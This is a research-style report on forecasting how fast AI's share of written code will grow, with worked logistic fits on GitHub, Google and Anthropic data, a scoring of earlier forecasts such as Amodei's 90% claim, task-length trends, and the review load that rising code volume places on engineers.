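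Published growth-curve fits for coding tools are hard to find. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) says that few studies offer quantitative diffusion models for any kind of AI. Its examples cover AI patents, a university, a financial company and 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but not coding.

Forecasters who lack data often borrow p and q from an older product. For example, *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) took p = 0.002 from research on earlier car technology. That is less than a fifth of the monthly p fitted here, and the gap is even larger if 0.002 is a yearly rate. A forecast for coding agents that used this value would have predicted much too slow a growth rate.

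### GitHub from 17% to 40%

The simplest worked example uses GitHub's count of pull requests drafted by agents. Their share was 17% in March 2026 and above 40% in September, according to EconoTimes.

1. The log-odds of 17% are ln(0.17 ÷ 0.83) = −1.59.
2. The log-odds of 40% are ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41.
3. The slope is (−0.41 + 1.59) ÷ 6 = 0.197 per month.
4. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the share has 2.61 left to climb, which takes 2.61 ÷ 0.197 = 13 months.

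The line therefore passes 50% in November 2026, 75% in May 2027 and 90% in October 2027. It takes another year to reach 99%, because the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%.

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. Rounding alone changes when the line reaches 90%, from early September 2027 if the shares were really 16.5% and 42% to early November if they were 17.5% and 40%.

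A line through two points also misses any change in the growth rate between them. Activity picked up around June, though GitHub didn't attribute the rise to any one cause. If the share had reached only 22% by June, the slope since then would be 0.29, and the line would reach 90% in June 2027, four months earlier.

Undetected agents matter more than either. If people and ordinary bots still opened only as many pull requests as in 2024, agents would have drafted 61% of the total in March and 85% in September. The slope would barely change, at 0.21, but the line would reach 90% in November 2026 instead of October 2027. Missing a steady share of agents' work mostly lowers the line and hardly changes its slope, so the growth rate is more reliable than the date it reaches 90%.

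### Google's slope doubled

Google put AI's share of its new code at more than a quarter in October 2024. According to EconoTimes, the share was 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The log-odds of 25%, 50% and 75% are −1.10, 0 and 1.10, so the log-odds rose by about the same amount in each interval. If the 50% figure dates from October 2025, the first rise took 12 months and the second took six, and the slope doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 a month.

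A forecaster who had only the first two points would have predicted 63% for April 2026 and 75% for October 2026, six months after the share reached that level. Adding Pichai's "well over 30 percent" from April 2025 makes the acceleration look steadier. If he meant 33%, the slopes for the three half-years were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.18.

The change in slope depends heavily on the date of the middle point, which is vague. The second slope was 1.6 times the first if Google's share was 50% in September, and 2.6 times if it was 50% in November. The counting rule could matter even more. Google's editor figures with and without pasted text differ by 1.8 in log-odds, which is almost ten months of growth at the faster slope. Even a partial change of rule, if Google made one, could therefore account for much of the apparent doubling.

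Anthropic's figures show the opposite distortion. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper on AI and open-source software, quotes Dario Amodei saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent of the code". By the company's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026. Plotted together, these figures make the share look flat for eight months, probably because the second uses a stricter definition than the first. Anthropic's merged code per engineer more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

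### Slopes from other series

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) has a better company series because it uses one method for almost a year. AI's share of submitted code in the organisation's major languages rose from 29.0% in April 2025 to 68.6% in March 2026, counting only code whose origin was recorded. The share of C++ changes written mostly by AI rose from 27.7% to 59.7%.

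| Series | Period | Slope per month | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, new code | October 2024 to April 2026 | 0.12 | January 2027 |
| One organisation, submitted code | April 2025 to March 2026 | 0.15 | December 2026 |
| The same organisation, C++ changes | April 2025 to March 2026 | 0.12 | June 2027 |
| DX, developers' estimates | Fourth quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.21 | March 2027 |
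| GitHub, pull requests an agent drafted | March to September 2026 | 0.20 | October 2027 |
| AI World, pull requests an agent co-authored | October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.24 | November 2027 |
| Census of public repositories, commits | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.50 | January 2027 |

The dates describe different populations, so they shouldn't be averaged. The slopes are more alike. Most lie between 0.12 and 0.24, which means the odds double every three to six months. The forecasts Sonar collected from developers, 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027, imply a slope of only about 0.04.

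The census in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* is the outlier. The AI share of commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in three months, and extending that line to 90% would be unreasonable. Log-odds are very sensitive to errors when a share is small. An error of one percentage point shifts them by about 0.04 when the share is 50%, and by about 0.5 when it is 2%. If the census had missed one commit in every hundred at both dates, the true slope would be 0.38 per month instead of 0.50. A forecaster should give very small shares little weight or leave them out.

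One recent series isn't rising. In late August 2026, Amplifying found an agent's mark on 21% of the 600 newest public pull requests. On 1 December, Amplifying (2026) found one on 17.8% of the newest 1,990. If the share had grown at GitHub's slope, it would have reached 33%. Sampling error can explain the small fall but not a gap of 15 points. However, the newest 1,990 pull requests probably cover only a few minutes of activity, and the mix of people and bots changes with the hour. Developers may also be removing the marks more often. The two samples are weak evidence of a slowdown, but they are the latest public data, and a forecast that leaves them out would look more certain than it should.

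### The ceiling

All the dates so far assume that the share can rise to 100%. With only two points, any ceiling above the second one gives a curve that passes through both. For GitHub:

| Ceiling | Slope per month | March 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 68% | 88% |
| 90% | 0.21 | 66% | 81% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 63% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.27 | 55% | 59% |

More data points can reveal a growth curve's ceiling only once growth has clearly begun to slow, which happens after the share passes half the ceiling. Fitting a logistic with a ceiling of 50% to the four measurements by Robbes and colleagues gives 15%, 23%, 27% and 31%, almost as close to the measurements as the curve with a ceiling of 100%. But for May 2028, the first curve predicts 50% of projects and the second 91%.

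Some ceilings come from how a publisher counts. GitHub's total includes pull requests from ordinary bots. If bots open 10% of the total, agents can never draft more than 90%. Anthropic includes generated files in its total, which has the same effect. The list of projects that Robbes and colleagues follow dates from August 2025, and some of those projects will have become inactive before adopting an agent but will stay in the denominator as non-adopters. These ceilings don't measure what AI can do, and a forecaster can often estimate them in advance.

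A ceiling could also reflect real resistance to AI code. RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies developers, examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in 15 critical infrastructure projects and found only dozens that were provably machine-written. RedMonk stresses that its method can only undercount AI, so the true share may be far higher. But maintainers of such projects may be slow to accept AI code, and if some never do, the ceiling for public software is below 100%.

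A pause in growth isn't good evidence of a ceiling either. Adoption among the established projects slowed between September and December 2025, and an early version of the study mentioned a possible slowdown. Growth then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. A ceiling fitted in December would probably have been far too low.

### Jumps when new models appear

The logistic curve is smooth, but adoption of AI coding tools comes in bursts. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI's share of Python functions rose sharply after the 2022 and 2023 launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and the next generation of language models. Adoption of agents sped up after Claude Code launched in February 2025, again in mid-May when several competitors appeared, and again in early 2026 after stronger models came out. Anthropic's own figures also grow faster after February 2025 and again in early 2026.

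Because of these bursts, the fitted slope depends on which dates the data cover. It is too steep if the data run from just before a major release to a few months after it, and too gentle if they fall between releases. GitHub's six months of data include the June pick-up, so 0.20 could be somewhat high as a long-run rate.

One remedy is to measure the slope over a period long enough to contain several releases. Another is to add a step for each release:

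log-odds = a + r × t + b₁ + b₂ + …

Each b is the jump from one release and applies only from that release onwards. Including the jumps describes the past better, but a forecast then needs the dates and sizes of future jumps, which nobody knows. With only a handful of data points, the model also has more unknowns than the data can determine. For most purposes it's better to keep the straight line and widen the range around it.

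The Bass model has the same difficulty, since p and q are constants. A better AI model makes a tool more attractive to everybody at once, which in effect raises p and q suddenly.

### New projects and old ones

An overall share can rise even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose the adoption rates that Robbes and colleagues found in April 2026, 72% for new projects and 26% for older ones, stay where they are, and new projects become a larger part of all active projects:

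| New projects as a part of all active projects | Overall adoption |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 49% |

Overall adoption rises by 18 points between the first row and the last, although adoption within each project stays the same. If that shift took two years, it would add about 0.03 a month to the slope of the log-odds, which is small compared with GitHub's 0.20.

The increase may be even smaller, because the sample of new projects is biased. If we use 39%, as in the earlier illustration, instead of 72%, the same shift would raise overall adoption by only five points.

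The effect should be stronger for code than for projects because, among projects that use agents, new ones use them more. Multiplying each group's adoption rate by its median share of AI-assisted commits (about 30% and 10%) gives a rough AI-assisted share of 22% of commits for new projects and 3% for older ones. If new projects went from producing a fifth of all commits to three fifths, the overall AI-assisted share would rise from about 6% to 14%. New projects' share of commits can also grow quickly. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers pushed code to GitHub more often in the latest year than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

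A shift from old projects to new ones can raise the overall rate only until nearly all active projects are new. The overall rate then roughly equals the new projects' rate and stops rising unless habits change. A logistic curve fitted to the total doesn't separate the shift in projects from changes in habits, and would extend both.

Following a fixed group of projects alongside the total separates changes in habits from changes in the mix of projects. The list of older projects from August 2025 is such a group. Adoption there more than doubled between October and May without any new projects joining, so habits were clearly changing. Bodkin and colleagues also identified 697 repositories that had at least one pull request in every quarter they studied. A fixed group is biased because it leaves out new projects, where agents are most common. Growth within the group shows the change in habits,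 and the difference between that growth and the total's shows roughly how much comes from the mix.

Adoption varied with age even among the new projects, none of which was more than about seven months old. Of the youngest tenth, 72% had agent files or mentioned them in the ignore file, compared with 44% of the oldest tenth. The new projects also use Rust about twice as often as the older adopting projects, and Java less than a quarter as often. A bank with twenty-year-old Java systems should therefore forecast from the older projects and expect to lag behind GitHub's total.

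### Making the forecast

A forecast that somebody else can check needs the following steps.

1. Choose one series with one unit, one population and one counting rule, and drop any point that breaks the rule. State what the series leaves out.
2. Plot the log-odds against time and look for bends. Mark the major releases on the same chart.
3. Put an error bar on each point. Bodkin and colleagues do this by bootstrapping, which means drawing repositories at random from their sample, with repeats, 2,000 times, and seeing how much the average varies.
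4. Fit several curves, including at least one with a ceiling below 100%.
5. Back-test each curve by hiding the latest point, fitting the rest and recording the miss.
6. Publish a range at least as wide as those misses imply, with the date of the forecast and the future figure that would settle it.

Three of the series are long enough for a crude back-test of the logistic with a ceiling of 100%.

| Series | Points used | Forecast | Actual | Miss in slope per month |
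|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024, autumn 2025 | 63% in April 2026 | 75% | 0.09 |
| DX | Fourth quarter of 2025, first quarter of 2026 | 46% in the second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 0.08 |
| Established GitHub projects | October 2025, February and April 2026 | 31% at the end of May 2026 | 32% | 0.02 |

Every forecast was too low because growth sped up during this period, and extending the old slope will always miss a speed-up. Three tests from the same 18 months don't prove that growth will speed up again in the next year.

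A back-test won't necessarily identify the right curve either. For the established projects, an exponential curve predicted 31.4% for the end of May, closer to the measured 31.6% than the logistic's 30.8%. But the exponential would eventually predict that more than 100% of projects use agents.

Applied to GitHub, the largest miss of 0.09 gives a slow slope of 0.11 and a fast one of 0.29. Together with the other curves, they produce these forecasts for September 2027:

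| Curve | Agents' share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, fast slope | 95% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, slope as measured | 88% |
| Straight line, 23 points every six months | 86% |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 81% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 75% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, slow slope | 71% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 59% |

A reasonable forecast of the share that GitHub will detect is about 80%, with a range from 60% to 95%. The share passes 90% in June 2027 with the fast slope, in September 2028 with the slow one, and never if the ceiling is 90% or lower. "Late 2027" is the middle of that range of dates, but quoting it alone leaves out the uncertainty about when, or whether, the share will pass 90%.

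The same method can project AI's share of all new merged lines, which the section on reconciling the estimates put at a little over 60% in late 2026, with a range from 50% to 75%. The table shows the projected share a year later, assuming a ceiling of 100% and slopes that roughly cover those in the company and survey series.

| Share in late 2026 | Slope 0.10 | Slope 0.15 | Slope 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
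| 50% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| 62% | 84% | 91% | 95% |
| 75% | 91% | 95% | 97% |

The middle cell is 91%, but the ceiling for all software is unknown, and a ceiling could only lower these numbers. A forecast of 75% to 95% for late 2027 is defensible. Uncertainty about today's share widens the range about as much as uncertainty about the slope does, so a good survey of today's share would improve the forecast as much as waiting a year for more data points.

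## Forecasts of software automation and how earlier ones turned out

A projection that AI will write 75% to 95% of code in late 2027 is one of many public forecasts of software automation. Some of the earlier ones have already come due, and a few were too vague to score.

### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the Council's transcript, he said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and that he expected this in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. The first deadline passed on 10 September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

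After making the forecast, Amodei said that the programmer would still have to specify what the app is for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design is secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date. People who repeat the forecast usually leave this part out.

He also didn't say whose code he meant. "What we are finding" suggests that he was describing Anthropic, but he was answering a question about jobs in general, and he went on to say that the same thing would happen in every industry. His later defence also fits the wider reading. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction had come true "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with".

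In September 2025, The Information ran a column headlined "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out", which treated the prediction as a claim about code in general. Its evidence was thin. The reporters asked Claude, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. They also quoted a startup founder who thought 90% was possible for the visible parts of websites but not for the systems behind them. The column's conclusion was still correct, since developers surveyed by DX estimated that AI wrote 22% of their merged code that quarter.

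In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged Amodei's forecast false, even on the more generous reading that it covered only Anthropic. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. If single-use scripts are counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Greenblatt first defined which code to count. The rule includes code that employees write or might plausibly have written, as long as it ends up in a shared codebase, and excludes code that models produce during their own training. Code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI still counts if it is the sort of code people do write. The 50% figure is an informed guess, because Greenblatt relied on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, not logs.

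Greenblatt also scored the forecast. A window of three to six months suggests that Amodei thought it about 65% likely to come true within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened, which was that it did not. Greenblatt, who expected nine to fifteen months, claims to have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", which means assigning that outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or above 70%.

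| | Around September 2025 | Early 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No published figure | More than 90% (September 2026) |
| Developers' estimates at DX's customers | 22% | 34% | 52% (spring 2026) |

Anthropic's latest figure, from its stock-market filing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an automatically written item on a Chinese finance site. The company's own count in May was "more than 80%". Anthropic therefore reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or slightly sooner if the May figure was as conservative as the volume check suggested. Greenblatt's estimate of nine to fifteen months was close. Amodei was right that the share would rise, but it took three or four times as long as he predicted.

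For all code, the forecast is off by much more. The middle projection from the last section, which starts from 62% in late 2026, would pass 90% around November 2027, 32 months after Amodei spoke.

Amodei's forecast about AI writing "essentially all" code can't be scored, because he said only that we "may" be in such a world. Greenblatt makes the same point in Amodei's defence.

### How the wording changed

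Within a year, accounts of the forecast differed. Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months. It judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic and false elsewhere, with AI writing 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. Amodei told Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true", then said it held for "many teams", though not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams", and its headline did not mention teams.

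In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei played down the 90% milestone, saying it had been reached "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". That is a fair description of the measure, but it would have been more useful when he made the forecast in March 2025.

### Three forecasts that are still open

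Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has projected that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported this in October 2025 without quoting him, so it isn't clear whether "generate" includes code that people then rewrite. The deadline is October 2030 at the latest. If AI's share of new merged code is 62% now and its log-odds rise by 0.15 a month, it will pass 95% in spring 2028, or around the end of 2028 if they rise by 0.10 a month. Scott's forecast now looks slow, and it would fail only if growth dropped to about a third of the recent rate or AI's share levelled off below 95%.

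SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, made a more precise forecast in February 2026. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), it estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub and would reach "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026". The forecast omits the word "public", which matters because most commits are private.

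Assuming the forecast also refers to public commits, the data available that spring supported very different projections. AI Focus puts Claude Code's share at about 0.65% in the week of 29 September 2025 and 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026. Extending that trend gives 58% by the end of December. But SemiAnalysis had already counted a 4% share in early February, and extending the trend from that figure to the March one gives only 10%. SemiAnalysis's forecast was between the two.

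Nobody seems to have published the December count yet. The nearest substitute is the mark that agents leave on pull requests. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* shows that Claude Code accounted for about three quarters of agent-marked pull requests in one week of October (1.6 million of roughly 2.1 million). Amplifying's samples of public pull requests found an agent's mark on 32.5% in late September and, according to its December report, on 17.8% at the start of December. If Claude Code's share was three quarters at both times, its mark was on about 25% and then 13% of pull requests, so the forecast could go either way. A count of commits would probably favour Claude Code more, because Codex, its main rival, rarely signs commits.

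Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast that Claude will write 99% of the company's code by the end of 2026. The published share rose from "more than 80%" in May to "more than 90%" in September, an increase in log-odds of about 0.20 a month. If that rate continues, the share will be about 94% in December.

The volume check gives a different answer. According to 金融界, the filing also says that in the third quarter of 2026 each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, people would be typing 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024, which nobody would believe. For them to type the same amount as in 2024, Claude must have written almost 98%. If they typed half as much, it wrote 99%. (The multiple was 8 one quarter earlier. Such a jump could come from a flood of agent output, from a change in what Anthropic counts, or from both.)

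So Clark may already be right about who writes the code but wrong by Anthropic's published count, which includes files generated by ordinary build tools in its total. If those tools produce more than 1% of merged lines, the published share cannot reach 99%.

### Writing a forecast that someone can settle

These forecasts would have been much easier to judge if each had named a unit, a population, a date and a data source.

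| Forecast | Unit | Population | Date | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% | "The code" | Not stated | September 2025 | None |
| Scott, 95% | Code | All code | 2030 | None |
| SemiAnalysis, 20% | Commits | Public or all | End of 2026 | GitHub's public history |
| Clark, 99% | Code | Anthropic | End of 2026 | Only Anthropic's own logs |

The data source is the part of a forecast that forecasters most often omit, and it matters more than the others. Naming a source also fixes the unit and population, and it shows who will be able to check the result. Clark's forecast has a clear population and date, but only Anthropic can determine whether it came true.

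Greenblatt's exercise shows why forecasts should include a probability. Amodei gave no probability for his, so Greenblatt had to infer one from the width of its time window before making any comparison. In the same talk, Amodei said he was 70% to 80% confident in a different claim, that within two to four years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer.

A forecast based on the GitHub projection might read:

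There is an 80% chance that GitHub will report in its 2027 Octoverse that agents drafted between 60% and 95% of the pull requests opened in September 2027. If GitHub changes what it counts as agent-drafted, the forecast applies to the old definition. If GitHub publishes no such figure by the end of 2027, the forecast is void.

The last two sentences are there because sources change. Google stopped treating its percentage as a useful measure after it reached 75%, so a forecast that depended on the next Google figure could not now be settled. The 80% is a judgement, because all three back-tests in the last section missed in the same direction and so nobody has the forecasting record needed to calculate it.

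A single short sample is also a poor basis for judging a forecast. Amplifying's figures for public pull requests rose and then fell by more than ten points between August and December, so a forecast of 25% would have looked right or wrong depending on the week it was checked.

### How AI can write all the code without doing all the work

AI could write nearly all code while people still did a great deal of the work. Patel made a good comparison in the interview with Amodei. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, already write the instructions that computers run, but they haven't automated programming, because people still decide what the program should do.

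Amodei agreed and listed milestones between the 90% forecast and the end of programming as a job. The table compares them with the situation in late 2026.

| Amodei's milestone | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of lines | Reached at Anthropic, a little over 60% for new code overall |
| AI writes 100% of lines | True of some individual engineers |
| AI does 90% of software tasks from start to finish | Not reached |
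| AI does all of today's software tasks | Not reached |
| Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | Not reached |

One of the individual engineers is Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. In January 2026 he still had his job but had not written any code for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

Anthropic describes software engineering work by seniority. New engineers are given tasks, such as repairing a broken export button. More experienced engineers are given goals, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and have to design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. If an agent writes all the code for the assigned tasks, AI's share of code can reach 100% and stay there while people still do all the work of designing approaches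 and deciding what to build.

Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 90% of the code, has measured this gap. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report published by KSL. It "led" 26% of that work, on a scale developed by Epoch AI, and people led the rest. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the parts that Anthropic measured.

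The share of work that Claude leads has risen from 1% in March to 26%. A logistic curve through those two points would pass 90% in January 2027, but a forecast based on two points, one of them close to zero, deserves little trust. Anthropic says it will publish the measure regularly. Forecasters of automation should prefer it to the share of code that AI writes, which has almost no room left to rise. Its drawback is that someone has to judge who led each piece of work, and Anthropic, which does the judging, also sells the model.

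Amodei also has a forecast about the later milestones that is still open. Nolan reports that at Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be doing most or all of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. AI will almost certainly not be doing all of it by then, since Anthropic found in August that no part of its research work was fully autonomous. Whether AI is doing most of it will again depend on how one divides up an engineer's job.

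### Forecasting from the length of tasks

Forecasters use trends in AI's share of code to predict when AI will write a given share of it. To predict when AI will automate whole tasks, they measure what it can do by itself and extrapolate.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. They ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model, in which the probability of success falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

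Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 50 minutes. Across models since 2019, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, and in 2024 and early 2025 roughly every four months.

Extending the trend from 50 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours requires a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings.

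| Length of task for a person | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 3.3 | January 2027 | March 2026 |
| One working week (40 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | January 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.6 | August 2029 | September 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 11.2 | September 2031 | November 2028 |

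By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so they are ahead of the trend in which task length doubles every seven months.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. That gap is 1.7 doublings, so the dates for 80% reliability come about a year later on the slow trend and seven months later on the fast one. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score the results. Much of an engineer's work is neither self-contained nor easy to score this way, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model copes with a large old codebase or a customer who hasn't decided what they want.

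The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a fuller model on top of this trend. Its milestone is an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. The model works roughly as follows:

1. It extends METR's time horizon, and allows each doubling to take less time than the last.
2. It assumes how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace the coders.
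3. It estimates how much partly automated coding speeds up AI research, and feeds that back into the growth of the horizon.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions, which gives a spread of dates.

The horizon needed for replacement is largely a guess, and it changes the forecast date a great deal. In the table, raising it from a month to a year delays the date by 14 months on the fast trend and 25 on the slow one. The feedback matters about as much. When the project published a new version in December 2025, it forecast full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the new version assumes a smaller speedup of research before coding is fully automated. Kwa and Greenblatt give very different estimates of the current speedup at Anthropic, and that disagreement leads directly to different forecast dates.

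Forecasting from time horizons addresses a better question than extending the code-share curve, but it rests on weaker measurements. Anyone can check a forecast share of pull requests next year, but there is no way yet to check whether a one-year horizon is enough to replace a coding team.

### Whether the work is good enough to accept

Passing automatic tests isn't enough for real software, because a project's maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the code. A forecaster could therefore track how often maintainers accept changes that AI proposes.

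That acceptance rate can be low even where AI writes all the code that goes in. When a reviewer rejects a change, the engineer can tell the agent what is wrong and let it try again, and the code that finally goes in is still AI's. Suppose that maintainers accept half of an agent's attempts, and that each attempt is an independent try. Then 100 merged changes take

100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 attempts

Someone has to judge all 200. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the number falls to 111. AI's share of the merged code is 100% in both cases. A rising acceptance rate therefore means less work for people, which the code share can't register. (Real attempts aren't independent. A model that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again, and then a person has to step in.)

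### What the record of forecasts suggests about the date

Amodei's forecast was too bold, but the 55% that developers in Sonar's survey forecast for 2026 now looks too low.

Forecasts of when human coding will end at leading companies also differ widely. In the interview with Patel in early 2026, Amodei expected AI to handle coding from end to end within one or two years, or by early 2028. In October 2025, Greenblatt's median forecast for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was the start of 2032, though he considered a date before 2029 plausible. The forecasts differ partly because research engineering includes more than coding. Amodei's record on the 90% forecast is a reason to think early 2028 is too soon. But AI's share of code has grown faster since Greenblatt wrote, which makes 2032 look late, so the most likely date is between the two.

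Forecasting from task length gives similar dates. Adding the delay for 80% reliability to the dates for month-long tasks gives spring 2028 on the fast trend and summer 2030 on the slow one. A reasonable forecast is that between 2028 and 2030, AI will become able to do nearly all the coding at a leading AI company, given a goal and a reviewer. Requiring year-long tasks instead would add one to two years.

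Other firms will follow Anthropic, perhaps without much delay. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic was about 50% in October 2025 by Greenblatt's estimate, and DX's developers reported 52% about seven months later, in the spring of 2026. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than startups because legal reviews and security permissions take time. The lag could grow for later milestones, because an engineer can switch to an agent in an afternoon, whereas handing over the choice of what to build means changing who is responsible for it.

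## Whether people can still check the code

The share of code written by AI can't rise above 100%, but the amount of code can keep growing long after the share reaches that limit. At Anthropic, the published share rose from above 80% to above 90% over roughly the same months in which each engineer's daily code went from 8 times its 2024 level to more than 45 times. People who check code have to keep up with its volume, which can't be worked out from the share.

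### How much there is to read

The load on reviewers depends on three numbers:

review hours per engineer per day = lines merged per engineer per day × part that people review ÷ lines a person reads per hour

As an illustration, suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day before AI tools, and colleagues carefully read every line at 300 lines an hour. Reviewing that engineer's code took 20 minutes a day. If the engineer now merges 800 lines a day, reviewing them at the same speed takes about 2.7 hours. A reviewer may go much faster through repetitive tests and much slower through code that handles passwords.

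| Output multiple | Lines merged per day | Time to read them all | Part read in one hour a day | Part read in 20 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 300 | 1 hour | 100% | 33% |
| 8 | 800 | 2.7 hours | 38% | 13% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 6.7 hours | 15% | 5% |
| 45 | 4,500 | 15 hours | 7% | 2% |

The last column doesn't depend on the assumed reading speed. If people used to read all the code and still spend the same time reading at the same pace, the share they read is one divided by the output multiple. At eight times the code, 88% goes unread whether a reviewer covers 150 lines an hour or 600. Only the hours change, from 5.3 at the slower speed to 1.3 at the faster one.

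In the eightfold row, a team can keep up if people spend a third of the working day reading code, which uses up much of the time that AI saved them. At 45 times the code, nobody could read it all, so most of the new code either doesn't need careful reading or doesn't get it.

### What several hundred firms did

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), has the broadest evidence on how firms responded. The August version uses data from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, on about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include commits, pull requests, progress on tasks in trackers such as Jira, calendar meetings, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

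The study compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose pull requests rise by 25% at firms that have just adopted agents, and by 10% over the same months at firms that haven't. The estimated effect of agents is the difference, 15 percentage points. This assumes that without AI, pull requests would have grown at the same rate in both groups. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that buying software involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is reasonable, but a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be quick to change other things at the same time.

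They separated assistants, which suggest code in the editor or a chat window, from agents. The table adds results from a November update, which covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the update and is the source for those results.

| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
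|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, could be chance | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | No clear change | No clear change | +14%, borderline |

Assistants also raised commits by 9%, their only statistically significant effect on code. All these gains are far smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found for individual adopters, probably because a firm's average includes people who didn't use the new tool.

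A finished task here means a Jira issue that the team has closed because the code is running in the live product. In the August version, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks after firms adopted agents. To check whether tasks had become bigger, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average prediction hadn't changed.

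The finished-work estimate has risen gradually. In January, Jellyfish summarised a first version, with data on 500 companies, as finding no significant increase in features shipped. The November estimate of 13.7% is slightly above the upper limit from the August data. Agents improved during 2026, so a version with data from 2027 may well show a larger increase.

The missing output is waiting for review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. According to Woodruff, the November version reports that time from submission to approval rose 56% and comments per change rose 39%. It also estimates that firms spent 43% more labour on review and 23% less on coding.

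Those last two figures fit the review-load formula. Lines rose by 44% and review labour by 43%, so an hour of review covered about as many lines as before. An hour of coding produced nearly 1.9 times as many (1.44 ÷ 0.77). AI sped up coding but not review, so the firms had people spend more time on review. If review had taken 20 minutes per engineer per day, it would now take 29.

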